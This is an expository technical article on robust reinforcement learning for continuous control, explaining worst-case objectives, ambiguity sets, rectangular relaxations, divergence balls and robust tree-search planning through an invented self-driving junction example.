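# Computable substitutes for the worst-case objective in robust reinforcement learning for continuous control, and their approximation error

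## The worst-case objective and what can stand in for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical score, and learns to increase its total score over time. Robust reinforcement learning looks for a way of acting that does well even when nobody knows exactly how the surroundings will respond, as long as the response is one the designers consider plausible. When quantities such as position and speed are continuous and the equations of motion are nonlinear, the worst plausible outcome is usually infeasible to compute. Practical methods optimise another number instead, and it matters greatly whether that number is above or below the true worst case.

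A self-driving car that approaches a junction, with another car coming from the side, is enough to introduce the terms. The *state* is a list of numbers describing the scene at one moment. Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, study a simulated junction of this kind and give each vehicle four numbers: two position coordinates, a forward speed and a heading. The *action* is what the car does at each step, in their case speeding up, holding its speed or slowing down. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action from what the car has observed so far, and a plan is the simple case of an action sequence fixed in advance. The *dynamics* turn the current state and action into the next state. Each step also brings a *reward* r between 0 and 1, here 1 at full speed, less at lower speeds, and 0 for good after a collision. The *return* adds the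 rewards up, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the value used in the 2020 experiments, a car that drives at full speed forever gets a return of 10, and only about 1.2 of it comes after the first twenty steps. When outcomes are random, "return" below means expected return.

The unknowns for the car are how hard the other driver will brake and whether they will go straight on or turn off. The parameter θ specifies both. Each θ gives a different model of the dynamics, so the return R(π, θ) depends on both the policy π and θ.

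### Model bias and the ambiguity set

The usual way to limit real trials is to collect data, fit one model to it, and choose the policy with the highest return under that model. A planner that does this is a *nominal planner*. It needs far fewer real trials than learning by trial and error alone, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff between using the real environment and risking model bias. *Model bias* is the failure that results from ignoring the difference between the fitted model and the real system. It tends to do more damage than the average size of the model's errors would suggest, because a search over many policies favours those whose return the model overstates. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that exploited model errors can lead to catastrophic failures.

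A better single model would solve this only in part. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions and policies that may vary with time, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. The theorem does not establish how much return is lost through such a reversal. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which reversals above a chosen size cannot happen, so an accurate model may still be adequate for short plans.

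From here on, we use invented returns for the junction, where the other driver may brake early, brake late, or turn off before the crossing point.

| Plan | Brakes early | Brakes late | Turns off | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross at full speed | 9 | 1.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Slow down, then cross | 7 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Stop and wait | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The return of 1.9 comes from a collision after two steps at full speed (1 + 0.9). A nominal planner whose data indicate early braking crosses at full speed, with a predicted return of 9, but gets 1.9 if the driver brakes late.

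The robust approach replaces the single estimate with an *ambiguity set* Θ, the set of all models on which the policy must perform well. Many authors, including Grand-Clément (2026) in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call it the uncertainty set. One of his constructions includes every model whose transition probabilities all lie within some ε of their estimates, with a smaller ε for transitions that the data cover well. For continuous systems, the set more often covers a range of values for a few physical parameters. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, give the example of a robot arm with unknown joint friction, actuator gains and link masses. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, use uncertain parameters to describe how other drivers behave in traffic.

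The *worst-case value* of a policy is its lowest return over the set, and the robust objective is to make that as high as possible:

V^r(π) = min over θ in Θ of R(π, θ), and the goal is max over π of V^r(π).

In the table, this "maximin" objective selects slowing down, which has a worst case of 6. With equal weights on the three drivers, an average-case planner would instead cross at full speed, which averages 7.0 compared with 6.8 for slowing down, because the better results of crossing at full speed in the other cases outweigh the collision.

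Grand-Clément describes the worst-case problem as a game in which the policy is chosen first and an adversary, often called Nature, then picks one model. The policy can react to what happens along the way, but the model stays fixed. Rectangularity removes this last restriction by assuming that the worst model may be chosen afresh at every state. With three columns, anyone can read off the minimum. But braking strength is continuous, so there are infinitely many columns, and Grand-Clément proves that checking whether a given policy's worst case falls below some threshold can be NP-hard even with finitely many states. *ADARL* (2025) also identifies continuous sets as the computationally demanding case.

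### Above, below, or unknown

A *surrogate*, V̂^r, is a computable quantity that a method optimises in place of V^r. The first question about any surrogate is whether it lies above or below V^r.

If V̂^r(π) ≤ V^r(π) for every policy, the surrogate is a lower bound and can certify a plan's performance. For example, a plan with a lower bound of 4 will return at least 4 under every model in Θ. Leurent and colleagues build such a bound from reachable sets, the sets of all states that some model in Θ could produce at a given time. At each step they enclose the reachable set in a simpler set and count the lowest reward inside it. The guarantee depends on correct code, because an enclosure that omits a reachable state, such as a collision, can make the computed bound too high. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, built a checker for enclosures of this general kind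 and found soundness bugs in two existing implementations.

A method that tries only some of the models and keeps the worst result gives an upper bound, since the minimum over part of a set cannot be lower than the minimum over all of it. If the plan to cross at full speed is tested only against a driver who brakes early and one who turns off, the worst result is 9, but the true worst case is 1.9. The return under a single estimated model is also an upper bound, provided the estimate lies in Θ, so a nominal planner maximises the crudest upper bound. An upper bound can rule out a plan but cannot certify one. One simulated driver who causes a crash proves that the worst case is at least that bad. Falsification relies on this logic, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines it as the search for a disturbance that makes a system violate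 a safety property. A search that finds no such disturbance does not prove that none exists. If Θ is finite and small enough to test every model, however, the minimum over the tests is the worst case itself.

For many surrogates, the sign of the error is unknown. A method may take the return under the estimated model and subtract an uncertainty penalty with a hand-tuned weight. The result can be above or below V^r, depending on the weight and the policy. Mixed constructions have the same problem. If a method samples some trajectories, draws a box around them and takes the lowest reward in the box, missing trajectories raises the result and using the box lowers it, and in general we can't tell which error is larger. These surrogates may still work well in practice, but they don't support a guarantee without a further argument about the size of the errors.

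### When a loose bound changes the choice

A lower bound guarantees a minimum return for any plan it is applied to, but a planner also uses it to choose between plans, which requires more than a valid bound. Leurent and colleagues stated in 2019 that maximising their lower bound raises the true worst case if the approximations behind it are tight enough. The junction example shows what happens when they are not. Suppose the surrogate is computed from an enclosure of the other car's possible positions, and the other driver in fact brakes early. The return under the true dynamics, V, is then given by the first column of the earlier table.

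| Plan | Surrogate V̂^r | Worst case V^r | True return V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross at full speed | 1 | 1.9 | 9 |
| Slow down, then cross | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Stop and wait | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |

Slowing down brings the two cars fairly close, and the enclosure includes positions that no single driver in Θ could bring about, some of them collisions. The bound for slowing down is therefore 2 below its true worst case. A car that stops well short of the junction almost entirely avoids the enclosure, so its bound is only 0.2 too low. The surrogate ranks stopping first, with a bound of 4.8 against 4, although slowing down has the better true worst case, 6 against 5.

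The *approximation gap* of a plan π is the difference V^r(π) − V̂^r(π). The ranking of two plans flips when their gaps differ by more than their worst-case values do. Here the gaps differ by 1.8 and the values by 1. A gap of the same size for every plan, however large, would not change the ranking. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (Ishikawa and Tamano, 2026) similarly observes that a certified lower bound changes the ranking of medical treatment rules only if the penalty differs from rule to rule.

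Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, have a general theorem about how much such mistakes can cost. They consider any true objective f and any proxy f̂. Let b be the best choice under f and c the choice that maximises f̂. Then

f(b) − f(c) ≤ min over x of [f(b) − f̂(x)] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)].

The first term is small if at least one good plan is scored close to its true value, but the second is small only if no plan is scored far above its true value. This is the main argument for a surrogate that underestimates. With a lower bound, the second term cannot be positive, so the surrogate only needs to be accurate about one good plan. An upper bound, or a surrogate whose error has unknown sign, must not seriously overestimate any plan the search might visit. In the junction example, with V^r as f, the first term is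 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 and the second is −0.2. The theorem therefore bounds the loss at 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, which is exactly the surrogate planner's loss.

A loose bound can also hide an improvement completely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies reward hacking, in which a policy raises a stand-in reward while the intended reward falls, and derives a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on an existing one. The paper constructs a case where a better policy exists but the bound is not above zero for any policy, so maximising the bound gives no certified reason to move away from the old policy.

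### Two kinds of conservatism

The last table has the shape that Leurent and colleagues prove in 2020 for their own surrogate. For every plan,

V̂^r ≤ V^r ≤ V.

The left inequality holds because the enclosure contains every state that a model in Θ can produce, so the reward received at each step is at least the lowest reward in the enclosure. The right inequality holds because V^r is a minimum over a set of models that includes the true one.

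*Conservatism*, the performance given up to caution, has a separate source in each inequality. The gap between V and V^r comes from requiring a worst-case guarantee, and it would remain even if V^r were computed exactly. The gap between V^r and V̂^r comes from approximating the guarantee. The return the car actually loses depends on which plan each objective selects. If the other driver does brake early, the best plan returns 9, the exact robust planner slows down and gets 7, and the surrogate planner stops and gets 5. Requiring the guarantee therefore lowers the return by 2, and approximating it lowers the return by another 2.

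Criticism of robust methods often conflates the pessimism of the worst-case objective with the error from approximating it, though the two have different remedies. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) argues that worst-case analysis is overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. This criticism concerns the objective, so tighter enclosures would not address it. A smaller ambiguity set might, and more data can provide one. Even then, some of the pessimism would remain in the 2020 version, because V^r also assumes the worst admissible disturbance at every moment, however precisely θ is learned. How much this caution lowers average return varies a lot with the task, and in the 2020 simulated junction it lowered the robust planner's average return only slightly.

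The inequality V^r ≤ V is guaranteed only if the true model lies in Θ. The left inequality doesn't need this assumption, because it compares two quantities defined by Θ alone. If the true model is outside Θ, V^r ≤ V can fail and the certificate may be meaningless on the road. For example, the three columns above don't include a driver who speeds up on seeing a gap, and slowing down before crossing might return 1 against such a driver despite its "guaranteed" 6. Leurent and colleagues build Θ from data so that it contains the true parameter with probability at least 1 − δ, so the guarantee is probabilistic. (Their appendix lists δ = 0.9, which by that definition guarantees a probability of only 10%. Elsewhere the paper calls δ itself the confidence level, so they probably meant 90%.) The probability also depends on the assumed form of the equations being right, and they warn that the guarantees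 are only as good as these hypotheses.

The right-hand inequality holds as long as Θ includes some model under which the policy does no better than under the true model, even if Θ does not contain the true model itself. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that ambiguity sets built as confidence regions give overly conservative solutions. They obtain the same robustness guarantees from sets that are not confidence regions, using Bayesian inference to choose each set's size and position.

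## Why the exact worst case is intractable, and the relaxation that lets it change at every step

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard for general ambiguity sets. A polynomial-time method for this evaluation would also solve many scheduling, routing and logic problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time.

### A hard worst case with nothing to decide

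Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that has no decision-maker. A traveller moves among n towns joined by one-way roads, starting at home and taking one road per step. The traveller earns a reward of 1 whenever they are at home and 0 elsewhere. Nature tries to make visits home rare by choosing the probability of taking each road. The probabilities leading out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those leading into it.

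The balance condition implies that the average time between visits home is at most n steps, so the traveller's return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). (By Jensen's inequality, irregular gaps give a higher discounted return than regular gaps with the same average.) Nature reaches this bound only if every trip takes exactly n steps, which requires a tour that passes through every town once before returning home. Deciding whether a road map allows such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. Anyone who could always decide whether the worst case is as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) could therefore solve that problem too.

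With four towns, roads between all of them and γ = 0.9, the worst case is about 2.91. Without the balance condition, the calculation is trivial because Nature can send the traveller away from home and then back and forth between two other towns forever. The return is then 1, the reward for starting at home. The problem is therefore hard because the balance condition links Nature's choices in different towns.

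### One unknown number shared by many states

A physical parameter creates the same kind of link. If θ is the other driver's braking strength, one value of θ applies at every position and speed the two cars might reach. *Dynamic programming*, the standard way to compute values, finds the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. For the worst case, it takes a minimum at each state separately. But the minimum at one state may require weak braking and the minimum at another strong braking, and a single value of θ can't produce both.

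Grand-Clément has an example small enough to check by hand. There are two possible starting states, A and B, each with probability 1/2, and only the first reward counts. One unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects both. In A the best action earns 1 − p on average. In B the decision-maker can take a safe reward of 0 or gamble, and the gamble earns 2p − 1 on average. If the policy gambles with probability g, its expected return is

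½[(1 − p) + g(2p − 1)].

With g = ½ this equals ¼ whatever p is, because the gamble in B hedges the risk in A. The safe policy, which skips the gamble, has a worst case of 0, at p = 1. A calculation that minimises state by state uses p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, so it values the hedge at −¼ and the safe policy at 0. It therefore selects the safe policy, even though the hedge guarantees ¼. The ranking flips, as in the junction example, because the gap between the exact and state-by-state values is ½ for the hedge and 0 for the safe policy.

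A policy can also benefit from learning the parameter when it is fixed. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the decision-maker repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, and Nature decides in advance which is which. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory picks at random every time and gets 2.37. A policy that picks at random once, learns from the result which action is rewarded, and takes that action from then on gets 4.29. If Nature could swap the two actions between visits, the first result would be no help in later choices, and no policy could guarantee more than 2.37.

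### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

The usual way to avoid this hardness is to drop the links between states. An ambiguity set is *s-rectangular* if Nature can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its choices at other states. Formally, the set is a product 𝒫 = ∏ₛ 𝒫ₛ, with one factor for each state s. Equivalently, if we take any two models in the set and use the first at some states and the second at the rest, the combined model is also in the set. In an *(s,a)-rectangular* set, Nature can choose independently for each pair of a state and an action.

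A set with one unknown braking strength for the other driver is not rectangular. Making it s-rectangular lets that driver brake hard when the cars are 20 metres apart and softly at 19. Making it (s,a)-rectangular also lets the braking strength depend on what our car does at that moment, so each action our car could take faces the braking strength that is worst for that action. Rectangularity ties Nature's choice to the state, not to time. But a moving car almost never returns to exactly the same positions and speeds, so in continuous control a choice at every state is in effect a choice at every step.

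With (s,a)-rectangularity the worst-case value V of a policy π satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*,

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ · inf E_P[V(s′)] ],

where the infimum (the minimum, if one exists) runs over the next-state distributions P that the set allows for s and a. In the s-rectangular case the infimum moves outside the sum over actions, since Nature must make one choice for all of them. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, credit this theory to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who both published in 2005.

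To solve the equation, a program starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side at every state, and repeats with the result as the new guess. This converges because the right-hand side is a *contraction*. If two guesses differ by at most d at every state, their worst-case expectations also differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γd. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a starting guess of 0, the error after k iterations is at most 10 × 0.9ᵏ, so 44 iterations bring it below 0.1.

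It is easy to see on which side this surrogate errs. Rectangularising a set means adding every state-by-state mixture of its models, and the original models all remain. A minimum over a larger set can only be lower or equal, so

V̂^r(π) ≤ V^r(π) for every policy π.

Solving the robust Bellman equation therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case return when the parameter stays fixed. The gap depends on how much further Nature can lower the return by changing the parameter between steps.

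*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* recalls that linear programming can find the best policy for one known model in polynomial time. Grand-Clément points out that the policy and the transition probabilities enter the return in much the same way, so it seems odd at first that maximising over the policy is easy while minimising over the transition probabilities is hard. The reason is that a policy picks its action at each state independently, whereas Nature's choices at different states may be linked. The rectangular relaxation removes those links, so Nature's problem becomes an ordinary decision problem with the sign of the reward reversed.

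It would also be hard to keep the robust Bellman equation without the relaxation. Li and colleagues cite a theorem showing that if the equation gives the correct worst case for every policy, some s-rectangular set yields an equivalent problem. So in practice, a method that works step by step is solving a rectangular problem, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

Letting the worst case change at every step adds no error for some uncertainties, because they really do change from step to step. In Li and colleagues' example of a drone in gusty wind, the distribution of wind speeds shifts during the flight. But the mass of a robot's arm stays the same throughout, so a rectangular set for it contains mostly impossible models.

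S-rectangularity is less cautious than (s,a)-rectangularity, which also drops the link between actions and so enlarges the set further. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) develops a common solution framework for a broad class of s-rectangular sets. With these sets, the best policy may have to randomise. In a two-state example of Grand-Clément's, Nature can hold a policy that always takes the same action to a return of 0. A policy that takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73, guarantees a return of about 0.85, because Nature has to choose one model before the action is drawn. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, Nature can choose the worst case for each action separately, so randomising gains nothing.

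### Balls around an estimated model

Rectangularity reduces the problem to one infimum per state and action, but that infimum still runs over infinitely many distributions. Its difficulty depends on the shape of the set. A common choice is to allow every distribution P within some divergence of an estimated one, P₀. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when outcomes come from P:

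D(P‖P₀) = E_P[log(P/P₀)].

The divergence D(P‖P₀) is 0 when P = P₀ and positive otherwise. For the ball of all P with D(P‖P₀) ≤ ε, the search over distributions reduces to a search over one number, λ.

The derivation is short. Take any P in the ball and any λ > 0. Since D(P‖P₀) − ε is not positive,

E_P[V] ≥ E_P[V] + λD(P‖P₀) − λε.

Now let Z = E_P₀[exp(−V/λ)], and let Q be the distribution obtained by multiplying P₀ by exp(−V/λ)/Z. Compared with P₀, Q gives more weight to outcomes with low values. Writing out the divergences shows that

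E_P[V] + λD(P‖P₀) = λD(P‖Q) − λ log Z.

As D(P‖Q) cannot be negative, E_P[V] ≥ −λ log Z − λε for every λ > 0. To see that the best λ closes the gap, choose it so that D(Q‖P₀) = ε. Then Q is itself in the ball, and with P = Q both inequalities become equalities. The result is

inf E_P[V] = sup over λ > 0 of { −λ log E_P₀[exp(−V/λ)] − λε }.

If ε is large enough for Nature to put all the probability on the lowest value, there may be no such λ, but the formula still holds in the limit λ → 0. Kim and Sreenath write the same formula with η = 1/λ.

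Suppose V is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and ε = 0.05. The best λ is about 1.17, which gives exp(−1/λ) ≈ 0.426 and Z ≈ 0.9 × 0.426 + 0.1 ≈ 0.484. The worst-case mean is 1.17 × 0.726 − 1.17 × 0.05, or about 0.79. The worst case roughly doubles the probability of the bad outcome, from 10% to 21%. The budget applies to every transition, so its effect compounds. A car that must get through ten such steps succeeds with probability 0.35 under the estimated model and about 0.10 in the worst case.

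A badly chosen λ makes the formula underestimate the true value, which is the safe direction for an error. In the example, λ = 2 gives 0.774 and λ = 0.5 gives 0.728, both below the true 0.793. Kim and Sreenath take advantage of this by training a neural network to predict η from the current state and action instead of solving for it at every step. They show that an error of δ in η changes the updated value only in proportion to δ², as one would expect near a maximum, where the curve is flat.

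The formula is a certified lower bound only if the expectation under P₀ is known exactly. When the expectation is estimated from samples at a fixed λ, the logarithm of the sample average is too low on average, so −λ log Z is too high on average. In the example, ten samples have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no bad outcome, and the estimated worst case is then 1.

Kim and Sreenath object to taking the lowest sampled value as a safe choice, because it corresponds to a much larger ball than the designer asked for. Putting all the probability on one of m equally likely samples gives a divergence of log m, which is 2.3 for ten samples, compared with a budget of 0.05 in the example. With continuous states, the divergence is infinite.

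### Outcomes that the estimate rules out

A more basic limitation of a KL ball is that, whatever the value of ε, nature can make outcomes more or less likely but cannot introduce new ones. If P₀ gives an outcome probability zero and P does not, the ratio P/P₀ is infinite and so is the divergence. For example, if the fitted model gives zero probability to the other driver speeding up on seeing a gap, so does every model in any KL ball around it. If the simulator is deterministic, P₀ puts all its probability on one next state. Every KL ball around it then contains only P₀, so the robust planner is the same as the nominal planner.

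Adding noise to the simulator avoids the infinity but leaves ε hard to interpret. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). A 10-centimetre error in the predicted position therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and 50 if it has one of 1 centimetre. Li and colleagues raise a similar problem with modelling customer demand in inventory control. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, raising the arrival rate from 1 to 2 customers per day gives a divergence of about 0.39, but raising it from 100 to 101 gives only 0.005. Knowing how wrong the rate could be therefore doesn't tell the designer what radius to use.

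*Wasserstein balls* use distance in the state space instead. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the minimum average distance probability must move to turn one into the other, so a ball of radius ρ includes distributions on nearby states to which P₀ gives zero probability. Suppose a deterministic model predicts that the car will stop 1 metre short of a collision. Stopping safely has value 1 and colliding has value 0. With ρ = 0.05 metres, Nature can shift 5% of the probability by 1 metre, so the worst-case mean is 0.95, compared with 1 for any KL ball.

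These balls have a dual formula too:

inf E_P[V] = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P₀[ inf over s″ of (V(s″) + λ·d(s′,s″)) ] − λρ },

where s′ is the next state under P₀ and d is the distance. It has a second infimum inside it, a search over all states s″ to which Nature might move s′. When V is a neural network this search has no simple solution. A cheaper alternative uses a bound L on how fast V can change with distance, since the worst-case mean is then at least E_P₀[V] − Lρ. That is one more lower bound, and in the stopping example it is useless, because V jumps from 1 to 0 at the moment of contact and no finite L exists. The designer also has to decide how many metres of position error count as much as one metre per second of speed error.

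### Robustness from an entropy bonus

All these methods change the value calculation. Another line of work starts from *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which is already widely used. It adds a bonus to the reward for the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's actions, mainly to encourage exploration. Practitioners had noticed that the resulting policies cope well with disturbances. In 2021, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved that, with a suitable reward, the maximum-entropy objective is a lower bound on a certain robust objective.

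Their theorem concerns tasks with a fixed number of steps T and no discounting. To bound the worst-case return for a reward r, the algorithm has to train on a different one,

r̄ = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H[s′ | s,a],

where H[s′ | s,a] is the entropy of the next state under the training dynamics. If J is the maximum-entropy objective computed with r̄, the policy's return under r is at least T·exp(J) for every model in the theorem's ambiguity set. The reward r must be positive everywhere and the next-state entropy must be finite.

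A simpler inequality shows where the logarithm comes from. For any disturbed model P̃, Jensen's inequality gives

log E_P̃[Σr] ≥ log T + (1/T)·E_P[Σ log r] − D(P‖P̃),

where P is the training model and D is the divergence between the trajectories that the two models produce. A policy whose log-rewards are high in training therefore cannot do very badly under a model close to P. The price is that the bound can be loose even with no disturbance. If the reward alternates between 1 and 0.25 for 20 steps, the return is 12.5 but the bound is only 10.

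These conditions exclude much of continuous control. In the junction task, a collision gives a reward of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the designer would have to give collisions a small positive reward, and the bound would depend heavily on the value chosen. Deterministic dynamics with continuous states have an entropy of minus infinity, so the theorem doesn't apply to them either. The designer also can't choose an ambiguity set Θ and get a bound for it, because the set's form comes from the proof and the set depends on the policy.

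Accounts of the result tend to drop the conditions. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Single agent robust deep reinforcement learning for bus fleet control*, train soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, to decide how long buses should wait at stops. They describe the theory as an equivalence between the algorithm's objective and a worst case over bounded sets of rewards and dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine prove an equality for disturbances of the reward, but only the lower bound for disturbances of the dynamics. The bus controller also uses its own shaped reward in place of r̄, and its total rewards are negative, about −430,000 compared with −530,000 for the alternatives. The improvement is evidence about that simulator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

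### Continuous states and the loss of contraction

A program can store one value per state and sweep through them all if there are finitely many states, but with continuous states it has to represent V approximately, usually as a weighted sum of chosen *features* of the state or as a neural network. Each sweep then applies the robust Bellman equation and *projects* the result, which means finding the function in the chosen class that fits it best. Li and colleagues explain that this can fail because the Bellman step shrinks the largest error over all states, whereas the projection minimises an average squared error and can increase the largest error in doing so.

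We constructed a two-state example that shows the failure. Every reward is 0, so the true worst-case value is 0 at both states. We approximate V by w at state 1 and 2w at state 2, where w is the only weight to learn, so w = 0 gives the exact answer. Nature may choose any probabilities for the next state. If the current w is negative, state 2 has the lower estimated value, so Nature always moves there, and with γ = 0.9 the Bellman target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w at both states. A least-squares fit that weights the states equally then gives a new w of (1.8w + 2 × 1.8w)/5 = 1.08w. The error grows by 8% with each sweep, so an initial w of −1 reaches about −10 after 30 sweeps and keeps moving away from 0.

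With a single fixed model, the standard remedy is to weight the fit by how often the policy visits each state under that model. If the next state were always state 2, that state would get all the weight, and w would shrink by a factor of 0.9 per sweep. This remedy does not carry over to robust evaluation, because Nature's choice of model changes with the current estimate of V, and the data usually come from a nominal model under which the policy visits other states.

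Earlier fixes kept Nature close to the nominal model. Li and colleagues discuss one condition that requires that no model in the set make any next state more than 1/γ times as likely as the nominal model does. This allows an increase of at most 11% when γ = 0.9 and about 1% when γ = 0.99. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and a nominal model that visits both states equally often, Nature could then move to state 2 with probability at most 0.56, and w would shrink by at least 16% per sweep. Later work showed that sets based on divergences, which include KL balls, can violate the condition whatever γ is. It proposed two other kinds of set, but their diameter has to be of order 1 − γ, so a planner that looks far ahead could be robust only to very small errors.

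Li and colleagues avoid these restrictions with a *mixture ambiguity set*, which is built from K complete models, such as a simulator run at K parameter settings. At each state, Nature picks K weights that add up to 1, and the next state follows the weighted mixture of the models. In an inventory problem, the models might be low, normal and peak demand. The set is s-rectangular, with the same weights for every action, so demand cannot depend on how much the shop has just ordered. Wiesemann and colleagues had linked actions through a statistical confidence region, but Li and colleagues note that this requires an explicit formula for the transition probabilities. The mixture set only requires that each of the K models can be simulated.

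The algorithm treats Nature as a second learner and alternates between two steps. In the first, it holds Nature's weights fixed, so there is only one model, and uses sampled trajectories to estimate the value of every combination of state, action and simulator. The projection is harmless here because the data come from the model being evaluated. In the second, it shifts Nature's weights at each state towards the simulators that have so far produced low values. If every mixture is allowed, the weight on simulator k is proportional to exp(−Sₖ), where Sₖ is a scaled running total of its estimated values. The algorithm computes these weights only at states it visits, so it never needs a table of all states. Its final estimate is a weighted average over the rounds. The method avoids the divergence described above because it keeps the minimisation over models separate from the projection.

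For a fixed policy, the estimate is within ε of the rectangular worst case at every state, with high probability, after about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is an error in the value, not a divergence budget. Even the problem with a single model requires this rate, so no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of K. Another algorithm uses this evaluation as a subroutine to find a policy within ε of the best at the same rate.

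The convergence proof puts no limit on the size of the set or on γ, but it requires that the process settle into its long-run behaviour at a geometric rate and that the features not be redundant. The theorem also covers only errors ε of at least 8/(1 − γ) times the largest error of the function approximation. With γ = 0.9 that factor is 80, so features accurate to 0.01 give a guarantee no tighter than ±0.8, on returns of at most 10. The method also assumes finitely many actions, so it suits a planner that chooses between speeding up, holding speed and slowing down, but not one that picks a steering angle from a continuous range.

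For a set that starts as a continuous range of parameters, this surrogate may overestimate or underestimate the worst-case value. Letting Nature switch and mix the K models at every state pushes the value below the worst case for a fixed parameter. Replacing the range with K settings can raise it, because the worst setting may lie between two of those chosen. Sampling error can go either way. If the K models make up all of Θ, only sampling and approximation errors can raise the estimate above the true worst case, and subtracting ε from the estimate gives a lower bound that holds with high probability.

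## Searching for the worst model by sampling and adversarial training

When the ambiguity set contains only a few models, a program can test a plan against all of them, so the difficulty is the number of plans. With three possible actions at each step, there are about 3.5 billion 20-step plans, so a planner has to choose which ones to simulate.

### Optimistic planning for a finite set

In 2008, Jean-François Hren and Rémi Munos published a planner for deterministic dynamics and a single known model. It builds a tree with the current state at the root. Each branch is an action, so a node at depth d stands for a sequence of d actions. To *expand* a node, the planner simulates all K actions from it. Nodes it has not yet expanded are leaves, and each leaf i gets two values:

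u(i) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_{d−1}, and b(i) = u(i) + γᵈ/(1 − γ).

A leaf's u-value counts the rewards collected so far, and its b-value adds the maximum reward of 1 for every later step. Every plan that starts with sequence i has a return between the two. Each other node takes the highest u-value and the highest b-value among its children. The planner always expands the leaf with the highest b-value, and when its time runs out, it returns the first action with the highest u-value.

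Leurent and colleagues extend this to M models. Each node holds M states, one per model, and a leaf's u-value is the lowest of the M reward sums. The b-value again adds γᵈ/(1 − γ), and the expansion rule stays the same. An expansion takes K × M simulated steps instead of K.

Suppose a car ahead is slowing down in the middle of a wide road and will pull over to the left or to the right. Our car can move closer, for a reward of 0.8, or hold back, for 0.7. If it moves closer, it must then pass on one side, which earns 1 if that side is free and 0 if the cars collide. If it holds back, it earns another 0.7 at the second step. With γ = 0.9, the two-step returns are as follows:

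| Plan | Other car pulls over left | Other car pulls over right | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close up, pass on the left | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Close up, pass on the right | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hold back | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

After the first step, closing up has a b-value of 0.8 + 9 = 9.8 and holding back has 9.7, so the planner expands closing up. Both ways of passing have a u-value of 0.8 and a b-value of 0.8 + 8.1 = 8.9. Holding back now has the highest b-value, so the planner expands it and gets u = 1.33 and b = 9.43. If the planner stopped there, it would hold back, and the best robust value would lie between 1.33 and 9.43.

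A tempting shortcut is to run the original planner on each model separately and take the lower of the two values. After closing up, the best continuation earns 1.7 in either model, so the shortcut gives 1.7 and the car closes up. But the two values of 1.7 belong to different plans, and whichever side the car chooses, one of the models leads to a collision. In general,

max over plans of (min over models) ≤ min over models of (max over plans),

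so the shortcut can only overestimate the robust value. Leurent and colleagues give a two-model counterexample of their own and take the minimum only at the end of each trajectory. They also rule out Monte Carlo tree search, which builds trajectories one state at a time, because their set is not rectangular.

Our car could achieve the 1.7 if it could see which way the other car was moving before choosing a side. The tree can't represent this, because it compares action sequences fixed in advance. Its value is therefore exact for fixed plans but only a lower bound on what a policy that reacts to observations can guarantee. Replanning after every step helps in practice, but the value used to choose the first action doesn't include that benefit.

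The *regret* is the robust value lost by taking the returned action instead of the best one. Leurent and colleagues prove that it is at most γᴰ/(1 − γ), where D is the depth of the deepest expanded node. With γ = 0.9 and D = 20, this bound is about 1.2.

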